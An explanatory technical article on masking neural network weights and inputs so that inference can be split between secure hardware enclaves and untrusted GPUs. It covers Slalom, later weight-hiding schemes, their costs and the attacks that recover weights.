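# Masking neural network weights computed on untrusted accelerators with secrets held in secure hardware

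## How a network is split between secure hardware and an untrusted accelerator

Weight masking lets a neural network run on a machine whose owner should not obtain the network's weights, the valuable numbers learned in training. A developer may want its model on customers' phones, in cars or on an office server, because the data must not leave the premises or because a remote server would reply too late. A competitor can then buy the hardware that holds the weights and take it apart. Under weight masking, a small piece of secure hardware in the machine keeps a set of secrets, and the fast processor beside it receives only a disguised copy of the weights. The fast processor does most of the arithmetic on that copy, and the secure hardware uses the secrets to recover the true results.

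*Slalom* (Tramèr and Boneh, 2018) pioneered this split to protect a user's input on someone else's server, which could read the weights. Later systems adapted the split to hide the weights. Liu, Ouyang and colleagues (2026) trace the history of these systems in *Hiding Directions, Leaking Structure*.

### Secure hardware and its limits

A trusted execution environment (TEE) is a hardware-isolated area of a processor. The rest of the machine, including its operating system, cannot read or alter the code and data inside it. Intel's SGX lets a program put part of itself into a protected region called an enclave. Arm's TrustZone divides the chip into a Normal World, where the operating system and apps run, and a Secure World for sensitive jobs such as managing keys. Newer designs such as Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP protect an entire virtual machine.

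A TEE can also sign a statement about the code it is running, and a remote party can check the signature against the manufacturer's public key. This process, called remote attestation, lets a developer send weights to a hostile device. In *Soter* (Shen, Qi and colleagues, 2022), the enclave on the customer's device attests itself to the developer, who supplies the encrypted model and the key. The enclave then decrypts the weights layer by layer, disguises them and copies the disguised weights to the GPU.

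Running the whole network in the TEE would be the simplest plan once the weights are inside, but memory is limited and computation is much slower than on a GPU. *ASGARD* (Moon, Kim and colleagues, 2025) puts the Secure World's typical memory at 10 to 32 MB, with no access to an accelerator. The SGX processors of 2018 reserved 128 MB for enclaves, while VGG16, a standard image classifier of the time, takes about 500 MB. An enclave that exceeds this limit must keep swapping encrypted pages in and out of ordinary memory, which is very slow. Tramèr and Boneh put the throughput of an unprotected GPU at at least 50 times that of the enclave. Shen and colleagues later measured latency up to 36.1 times the GPU's for a system that ran the whole network in SGX.

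Server processors have since removed much of the memory problem, because their TEEs can now protect many gigabytes. Chrapek, Copik and colleagues (2025), in *Confidential LLM Inference*, ran Llama 2 models entirely inside SGX and TDX on a single processor socket and lost under 10% of throughput compared with the same processor without protection. Across two sockets, SGX's overhead reached as much as 230%. The remaining slowdown is mostly due to CPUs being slower than GPUs. *Distilled Large Language Model in Confidential Computing Environment for System-on-Chip Design* (2025) reports that a GPU ran language models of 1.5 to 3 billion parameters about nine times as fast as a TDX virtual machine did. The gap widens with model size. Saini, Jiang and Liu (2026), in *Vulnerabilities in Partial TEE-Shielded LLM Inference with Precomputed Noise*, timed multiplication by just one large matrix per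 layer of the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 on a CPU with SGX. Each multiplication took over 70 milliseconds, or more than two seconds per generated token over the model's 32 layers.

Another option is to bring the accelerator inside the trusted boundary. NVIDIA's recent server GPUs have a confidential mode, which Chrapek and colleagues found reduced throughput by 4 to 8% on an H100. *EnclaveX* (2026) uses this mode to connect an Intel TDX virtual machine to an H200. On existing Arm chips, ASGARD uses a small trusted hypervisor to assign the chip's neural processor directly to a protected virtual machine, with almost no loss of speed. However, GPUs with a confidential mode are still rare outside data centers, and ASGARD does not defend against physical tampering with the chip. Masking schemes are for the many machines that have a TEE and a fast but untrusted GPU.

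### Linear layers and nonlinear steps

The split follows the division between a neural network's linear layers and its nonlinear steps. A linear layer multiplies an input x, a row of numbers, by a weight matrix W. Each column of W yields one output, the sum of the inputs weighted by that column's entries. Convolutions, the sliding filters used in image networks, are a special case. The nonlinear steps between linear layers include activation functions such as ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero; normalization; and softmax, which turns scores into probabilities.

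The linear layers account for nearly all the weights and nearly all the arithmetic. A linear layer with 768 inputs and 768 outputs, the width of the language model BERT-Base, needs 589,824 multiplications per input row, while an activation function applied to the result processes 768 numbers. Tramèr and Boneh found that nonlinear steps took about 1.5% of VGG16's computation on a single CPU thread. Transformers, the networks behind current language models, also multiply two sets of intermediate values together in attention, and this computation grows with the square of the text's length. These products involve no stored weights, so they matter less for theft. Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026) note in *Understanding the Security Boundary of Obfuscation-based On-Device LLM Protection* that recent systems send them to the GPU as well.

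Linear layers also allow a mask on the input to be removed from the output. If r is a secret row of numbers, then (x + r)W = xW + rW, so anyone who knows rW can subtract it to recover xW. This generally fails for nonlinear steps. For example, if a ReLU has an input of −3 and a mask of 5, the masked result is ReLU(−3 + 5) = 2. Subtracting ReLU(5) = 5 gives −3, but the correct answer is ReLU(−3) = 0. Multiplication by a positive secret number can be undone after ReLU, and Soter uses this, but most schemes leave the nonlinear steps in the TEE, where they take little enough compute to be practical.

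### Disguise, compute, restore

Each linear layer then goes through three moves, which Saini and colleagues call mask, offload and restore:

1. The TEE disguises the weights W as masked weights W̃, usually ahead of time, and gives W̃ to the accelerator. When an input arrives, the TEE usually disguises that too, as x̃.
2. The accelerator multiplies the two and returns x̃W̃.
3. The TEE performs the restoration, which turns x̃W̃ into the true product xW, applies the nonlinear step and prepares the input of the next layer.

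For example, let x = (2, 1) and let W have the columns (3, 4) and (1, 2), so that xW = (10, 4). The TEE multiplies the first column by a secret 5 and the second by a secret 3, and the accelerator holds the result, W̃, with columns (15, 20) and (3, 6). The accelerator returns xW̃ = (50, 12). The TEE divides the first entry by 5 and the second by 3 to recover (10, 4). At BERT-Base's width of 768, the TEE does 768 divisions per input row instead of the 589,824 multiplications needed to compute xW directly.

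The same example shows why the data passed between layers must also be masked. Suppose the next step is ReLU, which leaves (10, 4) unchanged, and the TEE then sends (10, 4) in the clear as the next layer's input. Anyone watching the accelerator can divide 50 by 10 and 12 by 4 to recover both secrets. Shen and colleagues found this leak while designing Soter, which closes it by multiplying the outgoing values by another secret number. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2024) point out more generally in *TEESlice* that an attacker who collects enough pairs of plain inputs and true outputs of a linear layer can solve a system of linear equations for its weights, even if the layer never leaves the TEE. Many designs, including Slalom, therefore add a one-time mask r to the input and subtract a precomputed rW from the output.

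Zhou and colleagues set three conditions on any disguise for the weights. The TEE must be able to recover xW exactly, its share of the work must be far smaller than the multiplication it avoids, and the masked weights must not help an attacker rebuild the model. Adding a fully random matrix R to W would meet the first and third conditions. But the TEE would then have to compute and subtract xR, which takes as much work as computing xW, so using the accelerator would save nothing. Practical schemes instead use disguises with enough structure to be undone with little computation, such as reordering columns or adding a matrix with few nonzero entries.

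Even when restoration takes little computation, overhead remains high because data crosses the boundary at every linear layer. A single VGG16 inference under Slalom moves over 50 MB between the TEE and the GPU. Zhou and colleagues timed one BERT-Base block under ArrowCloak, a 2025 scheme that combines several such disguises. The block took about 923 milliseconds, including 6 for GPU computation, 390 for transfer and 461 for restoration. Transfer and restoration account for most of the time, though a careful implementation would be faster than their prototype, which runs Python in the enclave and passes data through sockets.

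### What the attacker holds

The attacker is the owner of the device, or someone who has taken control of it. This person has access to everything outside the TEE, including the operating system, the GPU's memory, the masked weights and every value that passes between the TEE and the accelerator. Some schemes replace the masks from time to time, and the attacker can store each new version of W̃. Saini and colleagues also assume that the attacker knows the network's architecture and the full protocol, and lacks only the secrets in the TEE.

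Two further resources greatly help an attacker recover the weights. Developers often fine-tune a public pretrained model, called the base model, on private data. The attacker can identify the base model with standard fingerprinting techniques and download it. The attacker can also query the protected model, as any user can, and keep its answers as labeled examples. Li et al. and Zhou et al. both limit these examples to less than 1% of the size of the original training set.

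Researchers make different assumptions about how the attacker behaves. Zhou and colleagues assume the attacker follows the protocol and only watches. Shen and colleagues assume the attacker may also change what the accelerator returns, perhaps to ruin the developer's reputation or to feed a car false navigation instructions. Li and colleagues describe an attacker who tampers in order to steal, changing the GPU's results slightly and inferring hidden values from how the TEE's next output shifts. Because of the risk of tampering, some schemes have the TEE check the returned products.

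All of this work assumes the TEE itself is secure. It excludes physical attacks on the chip and side-channel attacks, which extract secrets from timing, memory access patterns or power use. Researchers have carried out both kinds of attack on real TEEs. Li and colleagues acknowledge that physical attacks are very strong, but exclude them because they take the attacker so much time and effort. A scheme that is secure under these assumptions could still be broken on a real device by an attack on the TEE.

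### Measuring a theft

An attacker can steal a model without recovering its exact weights by using the masked weights, public models and a little data to build a surrogate model that performs nearly as well as the original. Zhou and colleagues count an attack as successful when the surrogate's accuracy is within five percentage points of the protected model's.

That accuracy means little without two reference points. The black-box baseline is what the attacker reaches without using the masked weights at all, by fine-tuning the public base model on the small labeled set. This is as much as any scheme can hope to enforce, since an attacker could do it even if the entire network ran in the TEE. At the other end is full access, where the weights lie on the GPU in the clear. Zhou and colleagues measured both with the same 1% of task data:

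| Model and task | Black-box baseline | Full access to the weights |
|---|---|---|
| BERT-Base, sentence inference (MNLI) | 45.80% | 84.67% |
| ViT-Base, image classification (CIFAR-100) | 68.44% | 90.44% |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B, sentiment (SST-2) | 51.17% | 94.14% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, sentence inference (MNLI) | 72.36% | 91.41% |

The gap between the columns is the accuracy an attacker could gain by stealing the model. For Qwen2.5-0.5B the gap is 43 points, and the baseline is barely above the 50% expected from guessing between two options. For the larger Qwen model the gap is 19 points, so a surrogate with 80% accuracy would be a serious leak for the smaller model but a modest one for the larger.

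Li and colleagues applied the same measure to earlier designs, most of which kept a few layers or the largest weights in the TEE and left the rest exposed. Attackers with public models reached 3.85 to 4.56 times the black-box accuracy, compared with 4.57 times when nothing was protected. They attribute this to fine-tuning, which spreads private information through the whole network, so no small set of weights holds it all.

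A score at or below the baseline can overstate how safe the masked weights are. When Zhou and colleagues fine-tuned the masked weights directly, the surrogates averaged about 40%, below the average baseline of 62.51%, because scrambled weights are a worse starting point than the public model. A better attack, which first removed much of the masking from the same weights, averaged about 90%.

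## Hiding the inputs with one-time masks

Tramèr and Boneh designed Slalom for cloud services where a client sends encrypted data to a TEE on a server that already has the model. Slalom adds a one-time mask to each linear layer's input, which provably keeps the accelerator from getting any information about that input. Several schemes that hide weights also use this masking method.

### Turning the network into whole numbers

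A one-time mask has to be uniformly random, with every possible value equally likely. Ordinary fractional numbers cannot provide this because they have no natural limits. If a mask is a random number between −1,000 and 1,000 and the accelerator sees a masked value of 1,003, the input must have been at least 3. Whole numbers modulo a prime p avoid this problem because they run from 0 to p − 1 and then start again at 0, like the hours on a clock, so the range has no edges. These numbers form a finite field, a finite set in which addition, subtraction, multiplication and division by anything but zero all work.

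Networks store their weights as fractions, so Slalom first quantizes the weights and inputs, multiplying each by 2^8, or 256, and rounding to a whole number. An input of 0.7 becomes 179 and a weight of 0.3 becomes 77. Their product, 13,783, includes the factor of 256 twice, so the TEE divides it by 256 and rounds again, to 54. That represents 54/256, or about 0.211, compared with the exact answer of 0.21.

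Slalom uses the prime 2^24 − 3, or 16,777,213. The prime must exceed every true value in the computation, because a larger value would wrap around and give a wrong result. It must also stay below 2^24, because the fast 32-bit floating-point format represents every whole number exactly only up to that point. A product has 16 fractional bits, which leaves 8 of the 24 bits for the whole part and the sign, so a layer's outputs must lie between roughly −128 and 128.

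The image classifiers that Tramèr and Boneh tested stayed within the limit and lost little accuracy. On ImageNet, a standard image classification test, accuracy fell from 71.0% to 70.6% for VGG16, from 70.7% to 70.5% for MobileNet, and from 76.9% to 76.4% for ResNet-50.

### Masking and unmasking a layer

The work has two phases. In the offline phase, before any input arrives, the TEE draws a random row r for each linear layer and computes the unmasking value u = rW. In the online phase it takes the layers in turn, with all arithmetic modulo p:

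1. The TEE adds the mask and sends x̃ = x + r to the accelerator.
2. The accelerator returns x̃W, which equals xW + rW.
3. The TEE subtracts u, which leaves xW, and applies the nonlinear step. The result is the next layer's input, and it gets a mask of its own.

Take p = 101, an input x = (3, 5) and a weight matrix with the single column W = (2, 7). The true answer is 3·2 + 5·7 = 41. Offline, the TEE draws r = (40, 90) and computes rW = 80 + 630 = 710, which is 3 modulo 101. Online, it sends x + r = (43, 95) to the accelerator, which computes 43·2 + 95·7 = 751 and returns 751 mod 101 = 44. The TEE subtracts 3 and gets 41.

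The accelerator has seen (43, 95), which could have come from any input. If the input had been (10, 20), the mask (33, 75) would have produced the same pair. Exactly one mask produces this pair for each possible input, and all masks are equally likely, so the pair reveals nothing about the input, however much computing power the accelerator has.

In practice, the TEE saves space by generating its masks from a short secret seed with a cryptographic generator and recreating them when needed. Privacy then depends on nobody being able to tell the generator's output from true randomness. Tramèr and Boneh prove that, under this assumption, the accelerator's view of a run on one input is indistinguishable from its view of a run on any other.

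The proof fails if the TEE uses a mask twice. Suppose it reuses r = (40, 90) for a second input, (4, 9), and sends (44, 99). The accelerator can subtract the first masked input from the second to get (1, 4), the difference between the two secret inputs. An attacker who knows one of the inputs, perhaps from having submitted it, can subtract it from its masked version to get r, then use r to recover every other input masked with it. Slalom therefore uses each r and its u for one layer of one inference and then discards them.

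### Speed in 2019

Tramèr and Boneh published their evaluation at ICLR 2019. They used a desktop with an Intel Core i7-6700 processor, 8 GB of memory and an NVIDIA TITAN XP GPU, and ran the SGX enclave on a single thread. They measured how many images per second the system classified, relative to running the whole network inside the enclave. Besides masking, Slalom can have the TEE verify the GPU's results with Freivalds' check, a fast randomized test of matrix products.

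| Network | Check only | Mask only | Mask and check |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG16 | 20.3× | 13.0× | 10.7× |
| MobileNet, "fused" variant | 6.4× | 5.0× | 4.1× |
| ResNets of 18 to 152 layers | 6.6× to 14.4× | not reported | 4.4× to 9.0× |

MobileNet gains least because its layers are designed to need little computation, while the TEE still has to process every input and output. The fused variant removes the activation function between the two convolutions in each pair, so the TEE can treat the pair as a single linear layer. The masked ResNet figures measure only speed, because they come from a preliminary version that performed all the required operations but lacked properly constructed unmasking values.

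The GPU's computation took at most 10% of Slalom's running time, and the TEE's masking, unmasking and checking took most of the rest, so a faster GPU would have helped little. The unprotected GPU was 50 times faster than the enclave, and Slalom's speedup was well below that.

Part of VGG16's gain probably came from the enclave's small memory, which slowed the baseline. When the same processor ran the same code outside SGX, masking and checking sped up VGG16 by 8.1× instead of 10.7×. Current server TEEs have far more memory and many threads, so the 2019 speedups do not apply to them.

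### What the masks cost

These speedups count only the online phase. Offline, the TEE has to multiply each mask by W, the same multiplication it later hands to the GPU. Bruhns, Berndt and colleagues (2024), in *Slalom at the Carnival*, point out that the two phases together take longer than running the network in the TEE from the start. Slalom moves the slow work earlier, which helps a service whose requests come in bursts with quiet periods between them. A service under steady load uses up its masks and has to stop to make more.

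Bruhns and colleagues also found that the published Slalom code never ran the offline phase in the enclave. It computed the unmasking values outside, a shortcut marked "obviously insecure" in a code comment. The 2019 results therefore do not include the full overhead.

The method also requires storage, because the TEE can recreate r from its seed but has to keep u, which is as large as the layer's output. VGG16's linear layers produce 13.6 million output values per image, or about 54 MB at four bytes each, so preparing for a thousand images means storing about 54 GB. Slalom encrypts these values and keeps them in ordinary memory or on disk, and the TEE must load them fast enough to keep up with inference.

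Each linear layer also needs a round trip between the TEE and the GPU, for a total of 16 in VGG16 and 50 in ResNet-50. The GPU has to work in 64-bit arithmetic because the product of two field elements can reach 2^48, far more than the 32-bit format can represent exactly. The method does not extend to training because the weights change after every batch, so each stored rW is useless after one batch.

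### Masks from public numbers

*Slalom at the Carnival* moves most of the offline work to the idle GPU. For each layer, the GPU draws n random masks and multiplies each of them by W. Both the masks and the products are public. For every new input, the TEE picks a secret random subset of the masks, adds them up to get r, and adds up the matching products to get u. Because multiplication by W is linear, u equals rW, so the TEE gets rW using only additions.

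In the example modulo 101, let the public masks be (40, 90), (10, 20) and (7, 50), whose products with W = (2, 7) are 3, 59 and 61. The TEE secretly picks the first and third masks, which add up to r = (47, 39), and adds their products to get u = 64. The TEE sends (3, 5) + (47, 39) = (50, 44), gets back 4, and subtracts 64 to get 41 modulo 101 again.

With three public masks, an attacker can simply try all eight subsets. With many masks, finding the subset that produced a given sum is the subset-sum problem, which has no known efficient general solution. Based on the best published attack, whose running time grows as about 2^(0.283n) for n masks, Bruhns and colleagues conclude that 453 masks give 128-bit security, the usual standard. One set of 453 masks could then be used for about 2^226 inputs before a secret subset was likely to repeat.

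The scheme provably keeps inputs private if subset sums are one-way, meaning easy to compute and infeasible to invert. This is a stronger assumption than Slalom's, which is only that its random generator is good. The proof is also asymptotic, so it holds as the numbers grow but gives no guarantee for a particular size. It relies on a 1996 theorem by Impagliazzo and Naor, which requires p to have more bits than there are public masks. Slalom's 24-bit prime does not meet this condition with 453 masks.

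A more serious gap arises when the mask is a long row of numbers. One secret subset then fixes every entry, so each possible r is a combination of the same 453 public rows. An input row of BERT-Base has 768 entries, so at least 315 independent weighted sums of those entries are zero for all the public rows, and hence for every r. The accelerator can compute these sums on x + r and obtain their values for x. The theorem does not cover this case because it concerns single field elements.

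Using 768 or more masks could close this particular leak, but it would remove the savings. The TEE would have to add up about half of the masks and half of their products each time. For a layer with 768 inputs and 768 outputs, that takes about as many additions as there are multiplications in xW (589,824).

The scheme's speed advantage is an estimate. Bruhns and colleagues timed matrix multiplication on an NVIDIA H100 and in SGX on a server with two Xeon processors, and found the GPU 1,000 to 5,000 times faster. Dividing by 453, the number of multiplications needed to build the public set, they predict an offline phase 2.2 to 11 times faster than Slalom's. The estimate leaves out the time the TEE spends reading and adding hundreds of long rows, and also the time saved by using one public set for many inputs.

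A GPU that supplies the masks can also send false ones, such as rows of zeros, which would leave the input unmasked. The TEE therefore has to regenerate a random sample of the masks itself and compare them with those the GPU sent.

### Input masks for language models

The values passed between a language model's layers reveal the user's text. Batan Arachchige, Carpentier and colleagues (2026) tested in *SpliTEE* how much of that text an observer of the GPU could recover when the values are not masked. They ran 1,800 training prompts through Llama-3.2-3B, recorded the inputs to an early linear layer, and trained a second copy of the model to turn those inputs back into text. On 500 new prompts, the reconstructions contained about 72% of the original words and word fragments and scored about 80% on an automatic measure of similarity in meaning. Cleaning up the reconstructions with a stronger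 language model raised that score to nearly 90%.

Slalom's mask can hide those inputs, but it is less suitable for language models than for image classifiers for two reasons. The first is attention, which multiplies two matrices that both depend on the user's text. If the TEE masks both, the accelerator computes (A + R)(B + S) = AB + AS + RB + RS. The TEE can prepare RS in advance, but not AS or RB, which depend on the input. Computing those two terms after the input arrives would take more work than computing AB directly.

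*Securing Transformer-based AI Execution via Unified TEE and Crypto-protected Accelerators* (2025) therefore presents TwinShield, a system that uses Slalom's masks for linear layers but disguises the data in attention and softmax with a combination of secret scaling and reordering. TwinShield places about 87% of the computation on the GPU and runs 4.0 to 6.1 times as fast as earlier approaches. Batan Arachchige and colleagues object that the combination of scaling and reordering has no security proof and is open to algebraic attacks.

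The second difficulty is quantization. Batan Arachchige and colleagues rebuilt Slalom's masking for Llama-3.2-3B, using an Intel TDX virtual machine as the TEE, 8-bit quantization and a prime of about 10.5 million. They had the model write 200 tokens (words or pieces of words) in reply to each of 100 prompts, always choosing the most likely next token. None of the replies was identical to the original model's, and only 20.22% of tokens matched, which they attribute to rounding.

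Token matching is a harsh measure because one changed word alters everything after it. The replies were still 93% similar in meaning, and TwinShield's quantized models lost at most 1.9% in accuracy. The loss still matters to a developer who needs the protected model to behave exactly like the original.

SpliTEE avoids quantization by giving up the perfect secrecy of a uniform one-time mask. It adds Gaussian noise to the floating-point inputs and subtracts the noise's product with W from the result. As in Slalom, the TEE prepares each mask in advance and uses it once, but because the noise is not uniform, the masked value still leaks some information about the input. Lowering the privacy parameter ε reduces the leak by adding larger noise. Larger noise also makes floating-point rounding discard more of the true value's digits, which leaves an error after the subtraction. All 100 replies matched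 the original model's at ε = 10, 84 matched at ε = 1, and 10 matched at the strongest setting, where ε averaged 0.077.

At ε = 1 the reconstruction attack recovered fewer of the prompt's words than two unrelated prompts have in common, even when the attacker had trained on noisy inputs. The attack began to work again only at around ε = 2,500. This evidence is weaker than a proof. The formal guarantee covers a single masked operation and weakens with every further layer and generated token. Batan Arachchige and colleagues acknowledge this and rely on the attack results, so a better attack could succeed where this one failed.

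The two kinds of mask are similar in speed. SpliTEE was at most 43% faster than the Slalom version. It took about 8.4 times as long as an unprotected GPU, compared with 14 times for running the model entirely in the TDX machine.

*Good-Enough LLM Obfuscation (GELO)* (2026) has the TEE mix the hidden states, the model's internal representation of the text, using a fresh secret transformation for each batch instead of adding a mask. Like Slalom's r, the transformation must be fresh, and for a similar reason. An attacker who knows the model can defeat a fixed transformation by statistically comparing many runs.

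*SecureInfer* (Nayan, Zhang and Sun, 2025) splits a language model on a user's own device between an SGX enclave and the GPU, and one-time masks hide the values that pass between them. On a Llama 2 model cut down to four layers, with a Core i9-14900KF and an RTX 4090, it produced 8.44 tokens per second, compared with 1.81 for the enclave alone and 17.40 for the GPU alone.

It is unclear how much of that speed comes from masked outsourcing. According to the paper's summary, the GPU does matrix multiplications on encrypted data. But in the paper's list of components, the enclave does the attention and feed-forward multiplications, which are most of the work, and the GPU computes the activation functions and additions. The security test also doesn't evaluate the masks. In it, an attacker queries the model and trains a copy on its answers, which the system slightly randomizes.

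### The weights stay visible

Input masks are still useful when the weights are the secret, because an attacker who sees plain inputs and outputs can solve for the weights. Saini and colleagues list three systems built to keep the model confidential, ShadowNet, SLIP and TransLinkGuard, that add a one-time mask to the input as Slalom does. Some systems save offline work by building their masks from a small stored set, which weakens the protection. Even a perfect mask on x does not hide W, because the accelerator needs some form of W to do the multiplication. Under Slalom, it has the quantized weights themselves.

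This does no harm in Slalom's cloud setting, because the server that runs the GPU already has the model. On a customer's device, however, the GPU's owner is the person who should not get the weights, and may well have typed the input too. Tramèr and Boneh write that "Slalom does not try to hide the model weights from the untrusted processor."

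## Why weights are harder to hide than inputs

An obvious extension of Slalom is to mask the weights as well, by adding a uniformly random matrix R to W. The accelerator then holds W̃ = W + R, receives x̃ = x + r and returns their product:

(x + r)(W + R) = xW + xR + rW + rR

The TEE needs only xW, so it has to subtract the other three terms. Two of them, rW and rR, are products of a mask the TEE chose and matrices that stay the same across inputs. The TEE can compute their sum, r(W + R), before any input arrives, just as Slalom computes rW. The remaining term, xR, depends on the input, so the TEE can compute it only after the input arrives.

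The earlier example modulo 101 had x = (3, 5), r = (40, 90) and W = (2, 7). If we add the weight mask R = (60, 33), the accelerator holds W + R = (62, 40), receives x + r = (43, 95) and returns their product, 2. Offline, the TEE computed r(W + R) = 20. Online, it also has to compute xR = 3·60 + 5·33 = 345, which is 42 modulo 101. Subtracting 20 and 42 from 2 gives −60, which is 41 modulo 101, the right answer. But the TEE needed two multiplications to get xR, as many as it would have needed to compute xW directly as 3·2 + 5·7.

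If the mask R is dense, meaning that it has no pattern and hardly any zeros, the TEE needs as many multiplications to compute xR as it would to compute xW, whatever the size of the matrices. At BERT-Base's width, that is 589,824 multiplications per input row. The TEE also has to store R, which is as large as W, or regenerate it from a seed each time.

Computing xR on the accelerator doesn't help, because the accelerator would need R and could then subtract it from W + R. The TEE could disguise R with a second random matrix R′, but it would then have to compute and remove xR′, which takes as much computation as xR. Masked attention has the same problem.

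### A dense mask can stay on the weights

The TEE could draw one dense R, give the accelerator W + R and never change R, because R covers the same W each time. The difficulty of masking weights therefore doesn't come from reusing the mask. An input mask r has to change because it covers a new secret each time, and reusing it would leak information about the inputs.

The accelerator holds W + R, which is equally consistent with every possible W, just as a masked input is consistent with every possible input. Running a million masked inputs through W + R adds no information, because the accelerator computes each product from x + r and W + R, which it already has. The attacker learns only what the model's answers reveal to any user.

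If the same R masked two different matrices, such as two layers of the same shape or the old and new versions of an updated model, subtracting one masked matrix from the other would reveal the difference between the two sets of weights. A developer can avoid this by drawing a new R for each matrix and each update, so the main obstacle is having to compute xR for every input.

### Masks that are cheap to remove

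R needs some structure for the TEE to compute xR quickly. A sparse mask is nearly all zeros, and a low-rank mask is the product of two thin matrices. If R = ABᵀ, where A and B each have 768 rows and 8 columns, the TEE can compute xA and then multiply the result by Bᵀ. That takes 12,288 multiplications, 48 times fewer than for a dense mask.

This saving weakens secrecy. Perfect secrecy requires at least as many possible masks as possible weight matrices. The thin matrices contain 12,288 numbers, too few to cover every possible value of 589,824 weights, so W + R must reveal something about W. An attacker may also be able to find the pattern in the masks and subtract it. Liu and colleagues did this to ArrowCloak by estimating the small subspace that its masks share and removing it from the masked weights. Their attack uses the public base model and needs no queries to the protected one.

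However, structure helps an attacker only if they can find it. Cryptographers study trapdoored matrices, which look random to anyone without a secret key but allow fast multiplication by anyone who has it. A TEE could use such a matrix as R and keep the key secret.

*Practical Secure Delegated Linear Algebra with Trapdoored Matrices* (2025) builds on a long-studied problem called learning parity with noise. The assumption is, roughly, that adding random errors to a small share of the entries in a random low-rank matrix over a finite field makes it indistinguishable from a uniformly random matrix. A TEE that holds the errors and the thin factors of the low-rank matrix can still multiply by the resulting matrix quickly.

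The same trick reduces the offline work. If the input masks are the rows of a second trapdoored matrix M, the TEE can use M's trapdoor to quickly compute all their unmasking values at once as M(W + R). The security of this approach depends on the sizes involved. The largest savings would bring the TEE's work close to one operation per input and output, but the paper describes the security of learning parity with noise at the sizes they require as "not clear".

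*Optimal Marginal Mixing for Transvection-Based Trapdoored Matrices over Large Fields* (2026) studies a matrix built by a secret sequence of steps, each of which adds a multiple of one row to another. The accelerator would hold the final matrix. The TEE would keep the list of steps and replay it on its own vector, with one multiplication and one addition per step. A short list makes restoration fast, but it is still a conjecture that short lists produce matrices that look random. If a construction like this proves secure, a weight mask could be computationally hidden and still take little computation to remove.

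### Solving for the weights from inputs and outputs

Even a perfect mask on W fails to hide the weights if the attacker sees a layer's true inputs and outputs. For example, an attacker might know that a column of two unknown weights, a and b, turns the input (3, 5) into 41 and the input (1, 2) into 16. Then 3a + 5b = 41 and a + 2b = 16, so a = 2 and b = 7.

To recover the weights W of a layer with n inputs, the attacker needs n linearly independent input rows (none is a weighted sum of the others) and their outputs. Stacking the inputs into a square matrix X and the outputs into a matrix Y gives Y = XW, so W = X⁻¹Y, and one matrix inversion recovers every column of W. At BERT-Base's width, this takes 768 input-output pairs. A language model's layer processes one row per token, so a few pages of text can supply enough pairs.

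If the TEE applies the activation functions and sends each layer's input to the accelerator in the clear, the accelerator sees both a layer's input and its output after activation, which is the next layer's input. *SLIP-SEC* (Jain, Lokam et al., 2025) describes this attack for the worst case, where the activation function leaves its input unchanged or the attacker can invert it.

ReLU reveals slightly less to the attacker. It passes positive numbers through unchanged, so each positive output still gives an exact equation, but each zero gives only an inequality. With the weights above, the input (1, −1) produces −5, which ReLU turns into 0, so the attacker learns only that a − b is at most zero.

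The attacker can therefore discard the zeros and solve for each column using the inputs that gave it a positive output. If about half the outputs are positive, this takes about twice as many inputs, or roughly 1,500 for a layer 768 wide. A column whose output is never positive stays hidden, but it has no effect on the model for those inputs.

The remedy is a one-time mask on the values that pass between layers. *ShadowNet* (2020), a system for running image networks on devices with a TEE, draws a fresh mask for every convolutional layer and every inference. It leaves the model's input and final output unmasked because the attacker already knows both. This is safe in a network of several layers because the first layer's output and the last layer's input stay hidden, so the attacker never has both the input and the output of the same layer.

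Hiding the weights therefore requires the offline work and storage that Slalom needs for its input masks, plus whatever online work the TEE does to remove the weight mask.

### Splitting the weights between parties that do not collude

A dense mask gives the exact result and reveals nothing about W, but restoring the result takes too much computation. A second accelerator can solve this if its operator does not share data with the operator of the first.

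One accelerator holds W + R and the other holds R, and each matrix on its own is uniformly random. In the running example, the TEE sends x + r = (43, 95) to both. The first returns (x + r)(W + R) = 2 and the second returns (x + r)R = 59. Subtracting gives −57, or 44 modulo 101, which is (x + r)W. The TEE then subtracts rW = 3, which it prepared offline, to get xW = 41, so it does only additions and subtractions online.

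*Goten* (Ng, Chow and colleagues, 2021) develops this idea for training, which Slalom's prepared unmasking values cannot support. It uses three servers, two of which have SGX enclaves that hold the same data and share secret random seeds. The GPU of the third server draws a random row u and a random matrix V and sends the product uV to the enclaves, which can recreate u and V from the seeds. The enclaves compute the masked values e = x − u and F = W − V, and use the identity

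xW = xF + eW − eF + uV.

The first two GPUs may see e and F, but not x or W. The enclaves therefore split each of x and W into two random-looking shares that add up to the original, and give each GPU one share of x and one of W. Each GPU multiplies its share of x by F and e by its share of W, then adds the products. One of the GPUs also subtracts eF. The enclaves add the two answers and uV to get xW.

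This method adapts a 1991 protocol by Donald Beaver for multiplying secret numbers. Because both enclaves know x and W, they can compute e and F without exchanging messages, which cuts communication by about 75%. The TEE does no large multiplication, online or offline.

Ng and colleagues trained VGG-11, a smaller relative of VGG16, on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small images. Goten processed 196,733 images per hour, compared with 28,800 for their system that ran entirely in the TEE, a speedup of 6.84×. This figure combines timings of the GPUs and the network on three Google Cloud machines with timings of the enclave's work on a desktop, because the cloud machines did not support SGX.

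The servers also need a fast connection, because the speedup disappears below about 100 megabits per second and levels off at around 8× near 10 gigabits per second. Goten quantizes the inputs and weights of its linear layers, and it did not reach 90% accuracy within 200 passes over the training data, while the system that ran entirely in the TEE did. Goten could run on two servers if the enclaves prepared the random products themselves, but this would roughly double the running time.

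Secrecy depends on the three operators not colluding. The first two could add their shares to get x and W, and the third could combine V with either of the others' F to get W. Ng and colleagues suggest using competing cloud providers or prestigious institutions as operators. Assuming they won't collude is plausible for a hospital that trains a model in the cloud, but the assumption fails for a phone or an office server, where one owner controls all the hardware. Sending half of the work to a remote server would bring back the network delays that local deployment is supposed to avoid.

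*Accelerating 2PC-based ML with Limited Trusted Hardware* (Nawaz, Gulati and colleagues, 2020) instead reduces the role of the TEE. Its system, Otak, runs on two clouds that do not collude, and the model's owner uploads one random-looking share of the weights to each. The clouds then compute both the linear layers and the nonlinear steps using two-party computation, a family of cryptographic protocols for calculating on shared secrets. TEEs only help prepare random material in advance.

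Otak can also spread that preparation over TEEs from three vendors, so that breaking one vendor's hardware does not reveal the secrets. The code inside the TEEs is less than 1,300 lines, 14.6 to 29.2 times smaller than in earlier TEE-based systems.

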